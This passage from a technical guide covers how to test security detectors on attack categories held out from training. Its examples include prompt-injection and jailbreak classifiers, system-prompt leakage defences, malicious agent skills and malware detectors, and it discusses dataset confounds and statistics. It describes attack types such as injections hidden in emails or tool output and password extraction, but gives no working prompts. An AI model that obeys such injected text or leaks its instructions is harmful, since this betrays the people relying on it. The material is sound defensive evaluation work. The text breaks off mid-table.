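Training on older exploits seemed to make ModernBERT excellent at detecting new ones, mostly because it learned what a scanner's requests look like. After that training, it also passed on 89% of the safe twins. The classifier in the last row, which uses only a request's format, passed on everything in this test and 93% of all 423 exploits.

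Jev did respond to the attacks themselves, since it scored every exploit request higher than its twin. But its threshold came from browsing traffic and was so low that more than a third of the twins also scored above it.

Exploits published after a model's release give the best protection against pretraining exposure, but there are very few of them. The team found nine for vulnerabilities published after Jev's release on 15 September 2026. Jev passed all nine, but with so few, its true rate could be as low as 66%. Clef, released on 1 October, passed four of the five published after that date, which is compatible with a true rate from 28% to over 99%. All nine exploits belong to familiar classes of attack, so none of them represents a new category.

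### What other exposure checks can detect

Dates are less reliable when the developer doesn't say when a model's training data ends. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) uses flaws disclosed in September and October 2025, and assumes that the models' training data ended in the first half of that year. Every model missed one of the flaws, which the paper treats as a sign that nothing had leaked, but the models could still have read about the others. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) adds that a stated cutoff doesn't guarantee exclusion, and that new versions of a program may contain old code.

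Zibaeirad and Vieira tested eight models on vulnerabilities from before 2025 and from 2025. The models averaged 44.3% accuracy on the older code and 44.7% on the newer code, counting refusals as errors. This suggests that they had memorised little of use, but it is weaker evidence about stronger models, because none of the eight did much better than guessing on either group.

Testers can also check directly for memorised answers. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), three language models had to classify the code in each case of a public benchmark as vulnerable or not, given only the case's reference number. Their accuracy was between 49.8% and 51.6%, so they hadn't memorised the labels by number, though they could still have recognised the code.

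All these checks look for knowledge of particular test items. A model can pass them all even if its training data included thousands of explanations of SQL injection. For a language model, testers can usually establish only that a category was absent from everything they fitted themselves.

A model that predates the category would avoid this problem, if it were good enough at the task. Kisielewicz and colleagues tried T0, a language model trained before Log4Shell became public. They first checked whether it could detect cross-site scripting and SQL injection, both well known when it was trained. T0 rated those attacks as less suspicious than ordinary requests, with AUROCs of 0.19 and 0.23, so the team abandoned the Log4Shell test.

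## Safe examples and data sources that give the answer away

A tester can keep a category out of every fitted part and still get a misleading score if the safe and unsafe items come from different places. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes an Android malware dataset that combined 10,000 safe apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese app markets. One of the five features that counted most towards a classifier's "safe" verdict was the address play.google.com. The classifier had learned to use where an app came from to judge whether it was safe.

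Withholding a malware family from this dataset wouldn't expose the problem, because the withheld family would come from the same Chinese markets as the other malware, and the detector could catch it by recognising the market. A detector that relied only on a perfect source cue would catch 100% of the malware both in a random split and in every withheld family. Its seen-unseen gap would be zero, which would look like perfect generalisation.

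*What Malware Actually Does* (2026) takes its malware, which covers 37 families, from the MalwareBazaar collection and its safe programs from four other sources, including Windows system files. The paper acknowledges that differences in behaviour between the two groups may partly reflect where they came from. Withholding any of the 37 families would not remove differences due to source, because the withheld malware would also come from MalwareBazaar.

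BlueCodeAgent's tests on biased and malicious requests have a similar weakness, because all their safe items are MBPP programming exercises. Its high F1 on these tasks may come partly from how easy it is to tell these exercises apart from the unsafe requests.

### A category with only one source

The reverse problem makes a defence look worse at handling new categories than it is. If every example of a category comes from one source, withholding the category also removes the source, and either change could lower the score.

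*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 public collections of skills, which are installable packages of instructions and scripts for AI agents. One collection supplied 262 of the 330 malicious skills labelled as abusing resources or availability. A defence developed without that category might score low on it mainly because the collection is unfamiliar.

To separate the effect of withholding a category from the effect of withholding a source, the tester needs several sources that share a category and also contain others. Suppose collections A and B both contain path traversal and other attacks, and the test uses the path traversal attacks in A. The tester trains one version of the detector without collection A but with B's path traversal attacks, and another without any path traversal but with A's other attacks. If recall is 95% when the detector trains on everything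 except the test items, 90% without collection A and 60% without path traversal, the category matters much more than the source.

### Eighteen datasets of prompts

*When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin, measures what happens when the data source is unfamiliar. Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), attempts to extract secret information, and indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material such as emails. The ordinary prompts include work emails and everyday requests.

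The detectors are linear classifiers. In the main experiment, Fomin gives the language model Llama-3.1-8B a prompt and records its activations (the numbers the network computes internally) at the end of the user's message. Logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to produce a score.

AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin withheld one dataset at a time, after merging two that shared the same task and instructions. The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across four language models.

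Six datasets have an official test set, which allows a rough comparison for each:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and ordinary prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and ordinary prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
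| SafeGuard | Attacks and ordinary prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Attacks and ordinary prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different prompts from each dataset, so the small differences in the last two rows mean little.

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the main detector, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a larger set of features meant to be easier to interpret.

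A prompt's dataset often gives away its label, because six of the 17 datasets in the main test contain only malicious prompts and five contain only safe ones. Based on the published dataset sizes, a detector could label about 90% of all the prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset each one came from and giving that dataset's more common label.

### Does the source cue cause the drop?

The fact that a classifier can identify the source doesn't prove that the attack detector relied on it. Fomin looked for shortcuts by measuring how much each feature's weight depended on a single dataset:

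retention = the lowest value, over all withheld datasets, of (weight without that dataset / weight with all datasets)

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.4 when Mosscap is missing has a retention of 0.2 or less. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, and found 14 among the 50 sparse-autoencoder features with the largest weights. But removing all 14 changed average AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the drop.

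Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source. This lowered average accuracy on withheld datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a source seems to help detect attacks too. For example, a dataset of attempts to steal a password is recognisable partly by the attempts themselves. A check that predicts the source is easier to interpret if it uses only safe items, or only attacks from one category, because the type of attack can't then reveal the source.

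### Withholding a dataset or a whole category

Fomin also withheld all the datasets assigned to a category at once:

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset withheld | Accuracy, whole category withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (two datasets) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (two datasets) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injection (three datasets) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary prompts (five datasets) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

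Training excludes the dataset being tested in both columns. In the second column, it also excludes the other datasets in its category, so the difference between the columns shows how much those datasets helped.

Including harmful requests in the training data helped the classifier a great deal in detecting them. The two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, produce similar activations, so training on one prepares the classifier for the other. The loss of 26.5 points without them suggests that the classifier learned something specific to harmful requests that it couldn't learn from the remaining attacks, possibly their subject matter or just the way people phrase direct requests.

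The small change for jailbreaks has several possible explanations. The classifier may have learned enough from other kinds of attack to recognise them. Training on one of the two jailbreak datasets may never have helped much with the other, since one consists mainly of role-play and similar tricks and the other is multilingual. The category may also not have been fully withheld. Fomin mentions jailbreaks in describing the Jayavibhav and Qualifire datasets, which are not in the withheld group and so probably stayed in training.

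The average for indirect injection hides larger changes on individual datasets. Accuracy on LLMail, a dataset of attacks hidden in emails, rose by 9.9 points when the other two datasets were also left out of training. Accuracy on at least one of those two must therefore have fallen. Fomin suggests that they had added a confounding signal. One hides attacks in the output of software tools, and the other in emails, code and tables, so they may have taught the classifier patterns that were misleading for LLMail.

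Extraction attacks are the clearest example of the single-source problem. All the prompts that Fomin puts in this category come from the merged Mosscap dataset and share one set of instructions about protecting a password. Withholding the category is therefore the same as withholding the dataset, and nobody can tell how much each contributes to the fall from 99.5% to 79.4%.

### False alarms on unfamiliar safe items

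An unfamiliar source can also make a detector flag safe items. On the Enron emails, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, so the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

The effect was larger in *MaliciousSkillBench*. On a random split, a detector based on word frequencies had a false-positive rate of 9.4%. When the test data came from three withheld collections, the detector still caught 95.6% of malicious skills, but it flagged 340 of the 545 safe ones (62.4%). One collection accounted for 293 of those false alarms. A tester who measured only recall would have concluded that the detector worked well on new sources.

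Malicious skills make up 77% of the full dataset, which may have biased the detector toward labelling anything unfamiliar as malicious. Balancing the data lowered the false-positive rate to 43.3%, so the imbalance explains only some of the false positives.

Detectors can also miss harmful prompts from unfamiliar sources. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on activations from several language models. One classifier, using Llama-3.1-70B, had an accuracy of 99.4% on prompts from familiar datasets. It passed 94.6% of safe prompts from an unfamiliar dataset but caught only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. A test therefore needs unfamiliar sources for both safe and unsafe items.

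### A near-perfect result

With these problems in mind, a very high score on withheld categories calls for a closer look at the safe examples. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, present AdvGuard, which tries to stop users from extracting the hidden instructions that a developer gives a language model. They withheld four families of attack in turn:

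| Withheld family | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LeakAgent | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| PLeak | 99.90% | 0.00% |
| PromptFuzz | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| Zhang et al. | 100.00% | 0.00% |

The mean recall is 99.98%. Each round used about 2,000 test graphs, half of them safe, so these scores aren't based on a small sample.

AdvGuard builds its graphs by linking each query to the most similar earlier query in the same session, if the two are similar enough. Once at least 30 queries are linked and their total similarity is unusually high, a neural network classifies the group using the pattern of links and the similarity scores, but not the words in the queries.

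This design gives some reason to believe the result. The network can't memorise the vocabulary of the known attacks, and an attacker who keeps rewording a request will probably leave a similar pattern whatever method they use.

But repetition alone could also explain the scores. All four attack families produce many related queries, while much of the study's safe material is separate items, such as maths problems and sentences from film reviews. When Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard's components on three streams of conversations, a simple filter on total similarity, combined with a check of individual prompts, caught every attack. Adding the neural network mainly reduced false alarms, for example from 6.7% to 3.2% on the WildChat conversations.

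Someone who asks a model to revise the same paragraph 40 times also produces a long chain of similar queries. The held-out test gives little evidence of how often AdvGuard would block that person. Nayan and colleagues divided the safe prompts into training, validation and test sets, but they don't mention withholding any safe source. In their other tests, the false-positive rate reached about 3.4%. Even those tests may be too easy, because their conversations average between 4 and 12 turns and each would rarely contain 30 linked queries.

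### Checks for a shared cue

These checks can help show whether a detector has learned about the risk or about something else that the known and withheld attacks have in common:

| Check | Result that suggests a shared cue |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier on format alone, as Kisielewicz and colleagues did with web requests | It catches the withheld attacks |
| Train a simple word-count model on the same split | It does as well as the full detector |
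| Replace the harmful content but keep the phrasing | The detector still flags the item |
| Reword the harmless replacement | The detector stops flagging it |
| Test safe items that have the suspected cue | The false-positive rate rises sharply |
| Test safe items from a withheld source | The false-positive rate rises sharply |

*False Sense of Security* includes several of these checks. A word-count model was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar datasets, with most results above 95%, while the classifiers using activations scored above 98%. This shows that word counts are nearly enough to pass the test, but it doesn't prove that the activation classifiers relied on the same words.

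In a more direct check, the team had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers labelled only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests as safe. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions of two datasets, the classifiers labelled 82.7% to 100% of them as safe. The original phrasing therefore caused many of the false alarms. The rewording may also have made the requests look more like the safe training data, so some of the improvement could come from that resemblance.

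The most useful check for AdvGuard would be to run it on harmless sessions in which people reword one request at least 30 times. If it allowed nearly all of these sessions and still caught the withheld attacks, repetition alone couldn't explain its success.

### Choosing safe examples

The best starting point is to take safe and unsafe items from the same sources. For Android malware, that means collecting both kinds of app from each market. Where this isn't possible, the tester can sometimes put unsafe content into ordinary items. Kisielewicz and colleagues, for example, placed attack payloads in real browsing requests.

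The safe labels also need evidence. *MaliciousSkillBench* accepted only 2,251 of 48,217 candidate safe skills for its main dataset. It set aside skills whose only evidence of safety was that a scanner or marketplace hadn't flagged them. Such skills may include malware that scanners miss, and they probably underrepresent safe skills that look suspicious. It also removed 34 items that some collections had labelled safe and others malicious.

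A repaired version of each vulnerable snippet can serve as a closely matched safe example. The two versions share a project, author and style, so none of these can reveal the label. But repaired snippets aren't typical of safe code, and the repairs can introduce a new cue. If most repairs add a check, for example, a detector may learn to treat any code with such a check as safe. The false-positive rate on repaired code therefore doesn't predict how many false alarms a developer will see on ordinary code.

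Hard look-alikes are safe items that resemble attacks, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The classifiers in *False Sense of Security* wrongly flagged between 40% and 80% of such prompts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) tested LLM Guard, a publicly available tool for screening prompts. LLM Guard's macro-F1, the unweighted average of its F1 scores for safe and unsafe items, was 0.72 on a standard benchmark and 0.45 on one with hard look-alikes.

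A simple word-frequency model did best on the look-alikes, with a macro-F1 of 0.81, even though they are meant to mislead detectors that rely on suspicious words. The attacks came from one collection and the look-alikes from another, so the model may have learned differences between the collections. Like other safe examples, look-alikes need to come from sources that match those of the attacks.

Using the same safe examples for every withheld category makes the scores easier to compare. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) scored the attacks in each of nine withheld datasets against one shared pool of safe prompts. Only four of their datasets contained both safe and malicious prompts, so they couldn't have calculated an AUROC for the others from those datasets alone. But a shared pool can't match the source of every attack, so it works best alongside safe examples drawn from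 the same sources as the attacks.

Finally, the tester should withhold some safe sources from development. In each round, the tester could withhold one risk category and one safe source, then set the threshold on the remaining safe sources. Reporting the false-positive rate separately for familiar and withheld sources would show whether the threshold still works on unfamiliar material. When Fomin withheld all five purely safe datasets together, the false-positive rate was 9.5%, compared with 5.8% when each was withheld alone. The classifier was still trained on safe prompts from the mixed datasets, so the rate could be higher for a deployer whose ordinary traffic is unlike any of the training data.

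## Computing the drop and finding its cause

A detector that catches 60% of a withheld category may have lost a lot by not training on it, or very little. The answer depends on how much it would have caught with the category in its training data. For a category c, the seen-unseen gap is

gap(c) = S(c, seen) − S(c, unseen)

where S(c, seen) is the defence's score on c when c was available in development, and S(c, unseen) is its score when the tester withheld c. The average gap is the sum of the gaps divided by the number of categories. In the toy example, where the detector caught 18 of 20 examples of each seen type but only 13, 12, 4 and 1 when the tester withheld the type, the gaps are 25, 30, 70 and 85 percentage points, and their average is 52.5.

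### Why subtracting the unseen score from the seen score can mislead

Calculating a gap takes two versions of the defence. Many studies develop only one version, then subtract its score on the withheld categories from its score on the categories it was developed on. For a seen category a and a withheld category c, this simple difference is S(a, seen) − S(c, unseen). Adding and subtracting S(c, seen) splits it into two parts:

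simple difference = [S(c, seen) − S(c, unseen)] + [S(a, seen) − S(c, seen)]

The first bracketed term is the gap, and the second is the difference in difficulty between the two categories, which would exist even if the tester withheld nothing.

The second part can be large enough to reverse the sign. Suppose a detector trains on command injection and the tester withholds hard-coded passwords (passwords written directly into the code), which are easier to spot:

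| Category | Recall |
|---|---|
| Command injection, seen | 70% |
| Hard-coded passwords, unseen | 85% |
| Hard-coded passwords, seen | 95% |

The gap is 95 − 85 = 10 points, so withholding the categories hurt the detector's performance on them. The simple difference, 70 − 85 = −15 points, wrongly suggests that the detector does better on new categories, because it also includes the difference in difficulty, 70 − 95 = −25 points.

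The opposite error is to mistake a drop in score for a failure to generalise. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that scores 90 on the kind of text it trained on and 75 on another kind. If a model trained on the second kind scores only 70 on it, the first model's 15-point drop is not a failure to generalise, because the first model still does better on that text than the model trained on it.

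They checked how often this matters by testing 21 language models on over 14,000 combinations of training and test material, such as training on book reviews and testing on airline reviews. In most of the seven tasks, differences in difficulty accounted for most of the variation in the simple difference. The share was 96% for writing questions about a text. The main exception was identifying opinions about particular features of a product or service, where the share was 27% and the models did generalise badly.

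Differences in difficulty between categories roughly cancel if each category is withheld in turn, because each then counts equally as seen and unseen. The average simple difference is then close to the average gap, though the figures for individual categories can still be wrong. The differences in difficulty don't cancel with a single fixed division, such as BlueCodeAgent's 13 and 14 weakness types.

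### The matched comparison

A matched comparison removes the difference in difficulty by scoring both versions on the same test items. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets whose training and test data differ in realistic ways, uses this approach where the data allow it. One task is to find heads of wheat in photographs, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Wheat heads are harder to pick out where they grow close together, so denser fields alone could lower the score on the test images. The researchers therefore replaced some of the European training images with North American ones. Accuracy on North American images was 63.3% with this mixed training set and 49.6% with the original one.

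For a security defence, the procedure is:

1. Divide the category's examples into a development part and a test part, keeping near-duplicates together.
2. Develop the seen version with the development part included.
3. Develop the unseen version without it, adding the same number of unsafe examples from other categories.
4. Set each version's threshold on the same safe validation items, at the same false-positive rate.
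5. Score both versions on the category's test part and on the same safe test items.
6. Repeat the training several times and subtract the average recalls.

Step 3 controls for the size of the development set, which shrinks when a category is removed. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the category's test items after training on 1,000 attacks, 200 of them from the category. Trained on the same 200 and 600 others, it catches 88%. Trained on 800 others and none from the category, it catches 60%. Two points of the 30-point drop then come from having fewer examples, and 28 come from losing the category. The control is imperfect because the seen version has fewer examples of the other categories, 600 rather than 800. If those examples also help to detect the withheld category, the 28 points are an underestimate.

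In their matched comparison for path traversal, Kisielewicz and colleagues didn't replace the withheld attacks, which made up about 38% of their payloads, so ModernBERT had less training data. The smaller training set probably explains little of its drop on path traversal, because the model still handled nearly all attacks from the known families correctly.

Step 4 matters because two versions with the same threshold may have different false-positive rates. Suppose each flags any item that scores above 0.5. The seen version catches 90% of the withheld category and flags 5% of safe items, while the unseen version catches 60% and flags 1%, so the gap in recall is 30 points. If the unseen version catches 80% once its threshold is lowered to flag 5% of safe items too, the gap shrinks to 10 points. The other 20 points came from the difference in false-positive rates.

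Testers should measure recall at a false-positive rate that the deployer could accept, because recall can fall sharply at lower rates. One of the ModernBERT runs flagged 81% of withheld path traversal attacks when it could flag 5% of ordinary requests, but only 6% of the attacks when the limit was 0.1%. At the same two limits, the commercial model Jev flagged 99% and 82% of the attacks.

The two versions also need equal tuning. *WILDS* used the same settings for both, chosen for performance on data unlike the training set. This slightly disadvantaged the seen versions, so the published gaps are slightly too small. It would be fairer to tune each version separately with the same number of attempts, keeping the withheld category out of the unseen version's tuning, but this would take more computation.

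### A small gap is not the same as a good defence

A defence that never learned much about a category has little to lose when a tester withholds it. In the task of identifying opinions about particular features, Calderon and colleagues compared GPT-4, which saw four worked examples in its prompt, with a smaller model trained on thousands:

| Model | F1, familiar material | F1, unfamiliar material | Drop |
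|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 74.4 | 47.2 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4 with four examples | 51.0 | 47.9 | 3.1 |

GPT-4's drop is much smaller than the trained model's, but the two models are almost equally good on unfamiliar material. The trained model is far better on familiar material, so it is the better choice for anyone who expects mostly that. Reports should therefore always give the drop with the two scores used to compute it.

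Defences built on a language model have a third relevant score, which is that of the base model alone. Here are two invented defences:

| | Base model alone | Seen | Unseen | Gap | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence P | 88% | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 2 of 7 points (29%) |
| Defence Q | 30% | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 40 of 50 points (80%) |

A company choosing between P and Q should pick P, because it catches more attacks from both seen and unseen categories. But a researcher who wants to know whether a method carries over to new categories will learn more from Q, which kept most of its improvement on unseen categories. Nearly all of P's success on those categories comes from the base model.

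In a matched comparison, the base model's score cancels out, so the seen gain minus the unseen gain equals the gap. This doesn't hold for the gains Guo and colleagues report, because their seen and unseen tests use different items.

### Which scores to subtract

Precision and F1 depend on the share of unsafe items in the test, as the base-rate example showed, but recall at a fixed false-positive rate doesn't. If u is the share of items that are unsafe, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

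precision = r × u / (r × u + f × (1 − u))

For the defence in that example, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, this gives:

| Share of items that are unsafe | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.71 |
| 1% | 14% | 0.24 |

If the seen test has equal numbers of safe and unsafe items and the unseen test has nine safe items for every unsafe one, F1 falls by 0.15 even though the defence works equally well on both. The area under the precision-recall curve also changes with the share of unsafe items, because it depends on precision. For a defence that guesses at random, the area roughly equals that share.

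Calderon and colleagues saw the effect of such changes in a question-answering task where some questions have no answer. They first gave every subject area the same share of unanswerable questions, 20%, then let the share vary between 5% and 40%, as in the original data. Average drops changed little, but the worst ones grew. For the model RoBERTa-B, the largest drop compared with training on the test subject itself rose from 5 to 24 points.

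Scoring the same items with both versions keeps the share of unsafe items constant within a category, but F1 gaps aren't comparable between categories with different shares. F1 also mixes changes in recall with changes in false alarms. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of unsafe items, so it is a useful second score alongside recall. If recall falls a lot while AUROC hardly changes, the defence can still rank the attacks above most safe items, and the problem is the threshold.

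### Averaging over categories

An average over categories gives every category the same weight, while an average over items gives more weight to the large ones. For the seven withheld families of web attack, ModernBERT's results were:

| Summary | Attacks passed on |
|---|---|
| Average over families | 90% |
| Average over attacks | 81% |
| Worst family (path traversal) | 56% |

Cross-site scripting and path traversal make up about three quarters of the 7,448 attacks. Kisielewicz and colleagues had limited each to 3,000 payloads, so the average over attacks partly reflects that limit. That average would predict future performance well only if future attacks came in the same proportions. The average over families is better for predicting performance on a new family, but it gives the 23 Shellshock attacks as much weight as the 2,858 path traversal attacks.

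Averages can also hide a drop when they include categories that were never difficult. The AUROC of the prompt classifier in *When Benchmarks Lie* fell by 8.4 points when Fomin withheld datasets, but that figure includes collections of ordinary prompts that are easy to classify. On five datasets that contain both safe and malicious prompts, the accuracy gap was 12.5 points. A single AUROC for all the withheld datasets can also mislead, because each dataset has its own classifier and the classifiers' scores may be on different scales. Calculating AUROC for each round and then averaging is safer.

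The result for the worst category matters to anyone planning for a bad outcome. It is also the result most exposed to chance, because a small category can come last through bad luck, and testing more categories makes this more likely. For Amazon product reviews, where the groups are individual reviewers with few reviews each, *WILDS* uses the accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers instead of the minimum.

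### Counting categories, not items

A gap calculated from thousands of items can look very precise even when it varies widely between attack families. Kisielewicz and colleagues measured how often ModernBERT gave an attack a probability below 5%. Compared with the known families, this share was 1.8 percentage points higher for withheld cross-site scripting, 58.1 points higher for path traversal and 2.4 points higher for command execution. The average increase was 20.8 points, with a 95% interval of 20.0 to 21.6. These are simple differences rather than matched gaps, but matched gaps can look too precise for the same reason.

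The interval is narrow because it treats the three families as fixed and measures only how much the average would change with other requests from them. When the team resampled groups of similar payloads instead of single requests, the interval widened only slightly, to between 18.9 and 23.2. The team states that its intervals describe only these families. The average gives no reason to expect an increase of about 21 points in a fourth family, since none of the three had one.

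For a claim about new categories, each category is one observation. The standard 95% interval for the average is

average gap ± t × s / √K

where K is the number of categories, s is the standard deviation of their gaps, and t is 4.30 for three categories, 2.78 for five and 2.16 for 14. With the three web attack families, s is 32 points and the interval runs from about −60 to 101, so three such different families say almost nothing about the average for new ones.

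The same problem arises whenever test items come in groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for this grouping, for example when a reading test has several questions about each passage. If all the answers about a passage are right or wrong together, the passage counts as one observation. Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 859 per subject. With groups that large, a correlation of just 0.01 within subjects means the questions provide only as much information as about 1,260 independent ones. The study also compared neighbouring models in a top-ten ranking, which gave nine pairs. When the analysis accounted for grouping by subject, the test was too small to separate five or six of those pairs in nearly every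 resample.

Item-level intervals are still the right choice for a claim about a fixed list. If a company's policy covers exactly eight bias groups and the tester withholds each in turn, the company may want to know only about those eight.

### Resampling five categories

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests language models as a defence against AI-written social engineering, draws 20 families of scenarios at random, with replacement, 10,000 times. Each drawn family keeps all its variants. Every model gets the same draws, so a draw of easy families doesn't favour one model over another.

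To apply this to the seen-unseen gap, the tester draws K categories with replacement. For each category drawn, the tester draws training runs with replacement and calculates the gap from their average scores. The tester then averages the K gaps. After 10,000 repetitions of the whole procedure, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these averages form the interval.

With few categories, the bootstrap interval is too narrow. Suppose five categories have gaps of 2, 4, 9, 20 and 45 points, with an average of 16. Resampling the categories gives an interval from 4 to 31. This interval excludes zero, but that is weak evidence that withholding hurts on average, because no resample of these five numbers can average less than 2. The formula with t gives −6 to 38. It assumes that gaps follow a bell curve, which these don't, but it better reflects how little five categories can establish. The fact that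 all five gaps are positive isn't decisive either. If gaps were equally likely to be positive or negative, all five would have the same sign one time in 16.

Repeated training runs reduce a different source of error. ModernBERT's ten runs without path traversal had a standard deviation of about 11 points, so one run can easily be 10 points off and an average of ten has a standard error of about 3.5. But more runs can't make up for a lack of categories. If true gaps vary between categories with a standard deviation of 18 points and single runs add 11 points of noise, the standard errors are:

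| Categories | Runs per category | Total runs | Standard error of the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 9.4 points |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 8.2 points |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 4.7 points |

Twenty categories with one run each give a much better estimate than five categories with ten runs each, and take less than half the computation.

All these intervals assume that the tested categories are like a random sample of the ones the defence will meet. They rarely are, because datasets over-represent well-known risks. *Beyond Detection* says that its intervals are not guarantees about performance in deployment.

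### Can BlueCodeAgent's code results be told from zero?

For vulnerable code, BlueCodeAgent's gain over the base model was 0.05 with seen knowledge and 0.04 with unseen knowledge. The second figure matches the published results for GPT-4o, whose F1 rose from 0.642 to 0.679 on 280 snippets. Guo and colleagues give no intervals, but their counts allow an estimate. With U unsafe items, N safe items, T unsafe items flagged and F safe items flagged, the standard error of F1 is approximately

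2 / (T + F + U)² × √[(F + U)² × T × (1 − T/U) + T² × F × (1 − F/N)]

GPT-4o alone has T = 121 and F = 116, which gives a standard error of 0.016. The full system has T = 128 and F = 109, which gives 0.015. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the gain would be √(0.016² + 0.015²), or about 0.022, and the 95% interval would run from −0.01 to 0.08.

The errors probably aren't independent, because both methods judged the same snippets and both are likely to misjudge a difficult one. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval would be 0.01 to 0.07. Only the verdicts for each snippet would show which assumption is closer. The 0.04 gain may be real, but these results are not enough to establish it.

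The difference of 0.01 between the two gains is much less certain. The seen test used only part of the test cases. If it used half, its gain has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, and the difference between the gains has a standard error of 0.027 to 0.038. The 95% interval then runs from about −0.04 to 0.06 at best, and from −0.06 to 0.08 at worst. Rounding alone could account for the difference, because 0.05 and 0.04 could be rounded from two nearly equal numbers on either side of 0.045. Cutting the margin of error to 0.01 would take roughly 30 to 55 times as many snippets.

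These calculations account only for the choice of snippets. The 14 withheld weakness types are also a small sample, and Guo and colleagues don't report a gain for each type, so nobody can calculate an interval for new types.

### What a gap can mean

Several different causes can produce the same gap. This table lists the main ones, with a test for each:

| Result | Possible cause | Test | Result that supports this cause |
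|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap | The defence learned features specific to the category | Add back a few of the category's examples | Recall recovers quickly |
| Large gap | The threshold is too strict for the unseen version | Compare both versions at the same false-positive rate | Most of the gap disappears |
| Large gap | The development set became smaller | Remove as many examples from other categories instead | Recall falls by a similar amount |
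| Large gap | A source disappeared along with the category | Withhold the source but keep the category | Recall falls by a similar amount |
| Large simple difference | The withheld category is harder | Run a matched comparison | The seen version also scores low |
| Small or zero gap | Knowledge of other categories carries over | Withhold related categories too | The gap grows as more of them go |
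| Small or zero gap | Examples of the category leaked into development | Search for near-copies and wrong labels, then remove them | The gap grows |
| Small or zero gap | The base model knows the category from pretraining | Score the base model alone | It does nearly as well |
| Small or zero gap | Known and withheld attacks share a shortcut | Remove the suspected cue from all items and retrain | Recall on the withheld category falls |
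| Small or zero gap | The defence never learned the category | Look at the seen score | It is also low |
| Negative gap | Chance | Repeat the training runs | The sign changes between runs |
| Negative gap | The category's examples are mislabelled or misleading | Check the labels and correct them | The seen version improves |
| Negative gap | The category's examples displaced more useful ones | Add them without removing others | The gap becomes positive |

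A negative gap can also occur when a category is too hard to learn from directly. Calderon and colleagues compare this to a model that learns nothing from training on graduate-level mathematics, while one trained on elementary problems can at least solve the easiest graduate ones. Similarly, a detector might learn more about a subtle form of injection from simple examples of another form than from a few very complicated examples of the subtle one.

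Recall alone can't identify the cause of a drop. Two of the web attack detectors, ModernBERT and the n-gram model, both detected far fewer path traversal attacks when the team withheld that category. ModernBERT's AUROC on those attacks was still 0.889, averaged over three runs, so it ranked most of them above most ordinary requests, and allowing more false alarms would let it catch more of them. The n-gram model's AUROC was 0.553, little better than guessing. Changing the threshold wouldn't fix this, and the model would need either examples of path traversal or a different way of representing requests.

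Causes can also cancel each other out. For example, known and withheld attacks shared encoded punctuation, which hid most of the n-gram model's loss on cross-site scripting.

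## Results for malware families, withheld and newly emerged

Researchers have tested malware detectors on unfamiliar families either by leaving known families out of the training data or by training on older files and testing on families that first appear later. Many of the most detailed results date from before 2025 and involve malware and detectors that are now old. The exact scores are a poor guide to how current products perform, but the results still show which kinds of detector work best on new families and which test designs are misleading.

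### Static and dynamic features

For *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (2023), Dambra, Han and colleagues collected 100 malicious Windows files from each of 670 families. The files came from VirusTotal, which scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus products. The team trained random forests to tell this malware from 16,611 safe programs. One detector used static features, such as byte sequences, which can be read without running the file. Another used dynamic features, such as the files a program opens and the processes it starts when run in a sandbox. A third used both.

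The team then tested the detectors on 18,000 malicious files from 1,500 other families, each too rare in the collection to supply 100 files.

| Features | Known families, overall recall | Known families, average over 13 types of malware | Unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|
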